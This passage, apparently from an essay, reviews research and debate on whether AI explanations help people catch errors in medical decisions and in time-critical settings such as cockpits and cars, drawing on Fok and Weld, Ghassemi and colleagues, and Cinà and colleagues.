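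With explanations like this, even a poor system can help. In an example from Fok and Weld, a person classifies 80 per cent of images correctly and the AI only 10 per cent. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and classifies the rest herself, so her expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent.

This check can confirm that a maze has a way through, but not that it has none, because a highlighted path that hits a wall doesn't rule out other paths. Similarly, a radiologist can confirm a highlighted fracture, but if the system reports no fracture, no highlight can show her that the film is clear, and she has to search it as she would without the system. Highlighting is therefore least useful for catching missed fractures, which may be the errors she most needs to catch.

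#### A case that does not

Fok and Weld give a contrasting example in which a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The highlighted words may be exactly what influenced the system, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. A reader can discover this only by reading the rest of the review, which the system was supposed to make unnecessary.

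The pneumonia model has the same limitation, even though doctors can read it. If it gives a patient a 30 per cent risk of death, its curves show exactly how it reached that figure, but not whether the patient will die. A doctor may notice that asthma lowered the score and reject the prediction. She then has to assess the patient herself, and the prediction may still have been about right for other reasons.

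Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets people verify the answer. They accept that faithful explanations may help with debugging or auditing a model, and that an explanation sometimes exposes an error so blatant that people reject the output. Jabbour and colleagues tried to create that situation with their heat maps, but most of the harm remained.

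### The dispute over explanations at the bedside

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods were unlikely to give clinicians the trust, transparency or protection from bias that people hoped for when treating individual patients. They recommended rigorously validating the model instead, on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere, and warned against requiring explanations for clinical use.

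Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this criticism applies mainly to images. When a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor does not know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Inputs from health records have clear meanings, so a doctor who learns that a prediction depended on glucose and body mass index may be able to judge whether it makes sense.

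That helps someone reviewing the model, as the asthma rule showed, but it is less clear that it helps a clinician at the bedside. Bathrooms and square feet also have clear meanings, yet people who could see how the model used them corrected fewer of its errors. Many of the unsuccessful comparisons in Fok and Weld's table also used tabular data with named inputs.

Critics also say that explanations encourage bias, for example by making people more willing to accept an output that confirms what they already believe. Cinà and colleagues reply that many researchers misuse *p*-values too, but that this is not a good argument for abandoning significance testing. They recommend training users and designing better interfaces. This is sensible, but a developer who relies on training should repeat the trial with trained clinicians and show that they catch more errors.

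Cinà and colleagues' strongest reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that hospitals can use both explanation and validation. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their participants may not resemble the patients who will later use the treatment. If an explanation shows that a model is medically implausible, developers can reject the model before a trial puts anyone at risk. Ghassemi and colleagues could accept much of this. Cinà and colleagues themselves describe them as objecting to explanations of individual cases while allowing that explanations can be useful at a general level.

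Ethicists also disagree about whether decision-support software must be explainable. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* reviewed 44 publications, of which 27 held that explainability was not an ethical requirement and 17 that it was. Many of the 27 said that the answer could depend on context. A major argument against the requirement is that medicine already tolerates opaque decisions, so demanding explanations from software would be a double standard. Cinà and colleagues respond that medicine does not treat all its tools alike. Patients can take a drug whose mechanism nobody knows, but hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because the operator has to understand how they can fail.

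*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reports another defence, which compares explanations of AI to the ideal gas law, a simplification that still helps people understand how gases behave. The comparison is partly fair, but physicists know when the law fails, such as at very high pressure. A doctor looking at a heat map usually has no information about its limits.

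### What a pilot or driver can use within seconds

The medical trials are only a rough guide to a cockpit or a car, where people have much less time. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* warns that, under time pressure or a heavy workload, an explanation can anchor people to the system's assessment of the situation and make them less likely to notice errors. It also reports that people over-rely on advice less often if they form their own judgement first. This fits the third apartment experiment, in which participants set their own prices before seeing the model's.

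A pilot 16 seconds from touchdown has no time to make an independent assessment and then compare it with the display, but she can do part of the work before the descent. If the airport chart shows a broad taxiway to the left of the runway, she can decide in advance which strip she expects the display to outline. A glance may then be enough to check the display, which is the kind of easy verification Fok and Weld have in mind.

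A short warning that conditions are unusual may also help, as it did in the fourth apartment experiment. That warning directed people's attention to the apartment without explaining the model. However, the researchers wrote it themselves and knew it was correct, whereas a warning system in an airplane would miss some errors and raise false alarms. In the earlier example, about 91 per cent of the outlines the display withheld were correct. A crew that keeps losing correct outlines may start to ignore the warnings, so a trial should include a realistic number of false alarms.

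A driver has a similar need. If her car displays "camera blocked, take over", she knows what to do. An explanation of why the network mistook a figure on a bus advertisement for a pedestrian would only distract her while driving. Engineers can work that out later from the recorded images, and EASA likewise allows time-critical decisions to be explained afterwards.

The trial should measure both whether people notice the error and whether they act in time. For the runway detector, researchers could count the simulated approaches on which the pilot rejects a wrong outline while the airplane can still climb away safely. A pilot who realises only after touchdown that she is on the taxiway has noticed the error too late.
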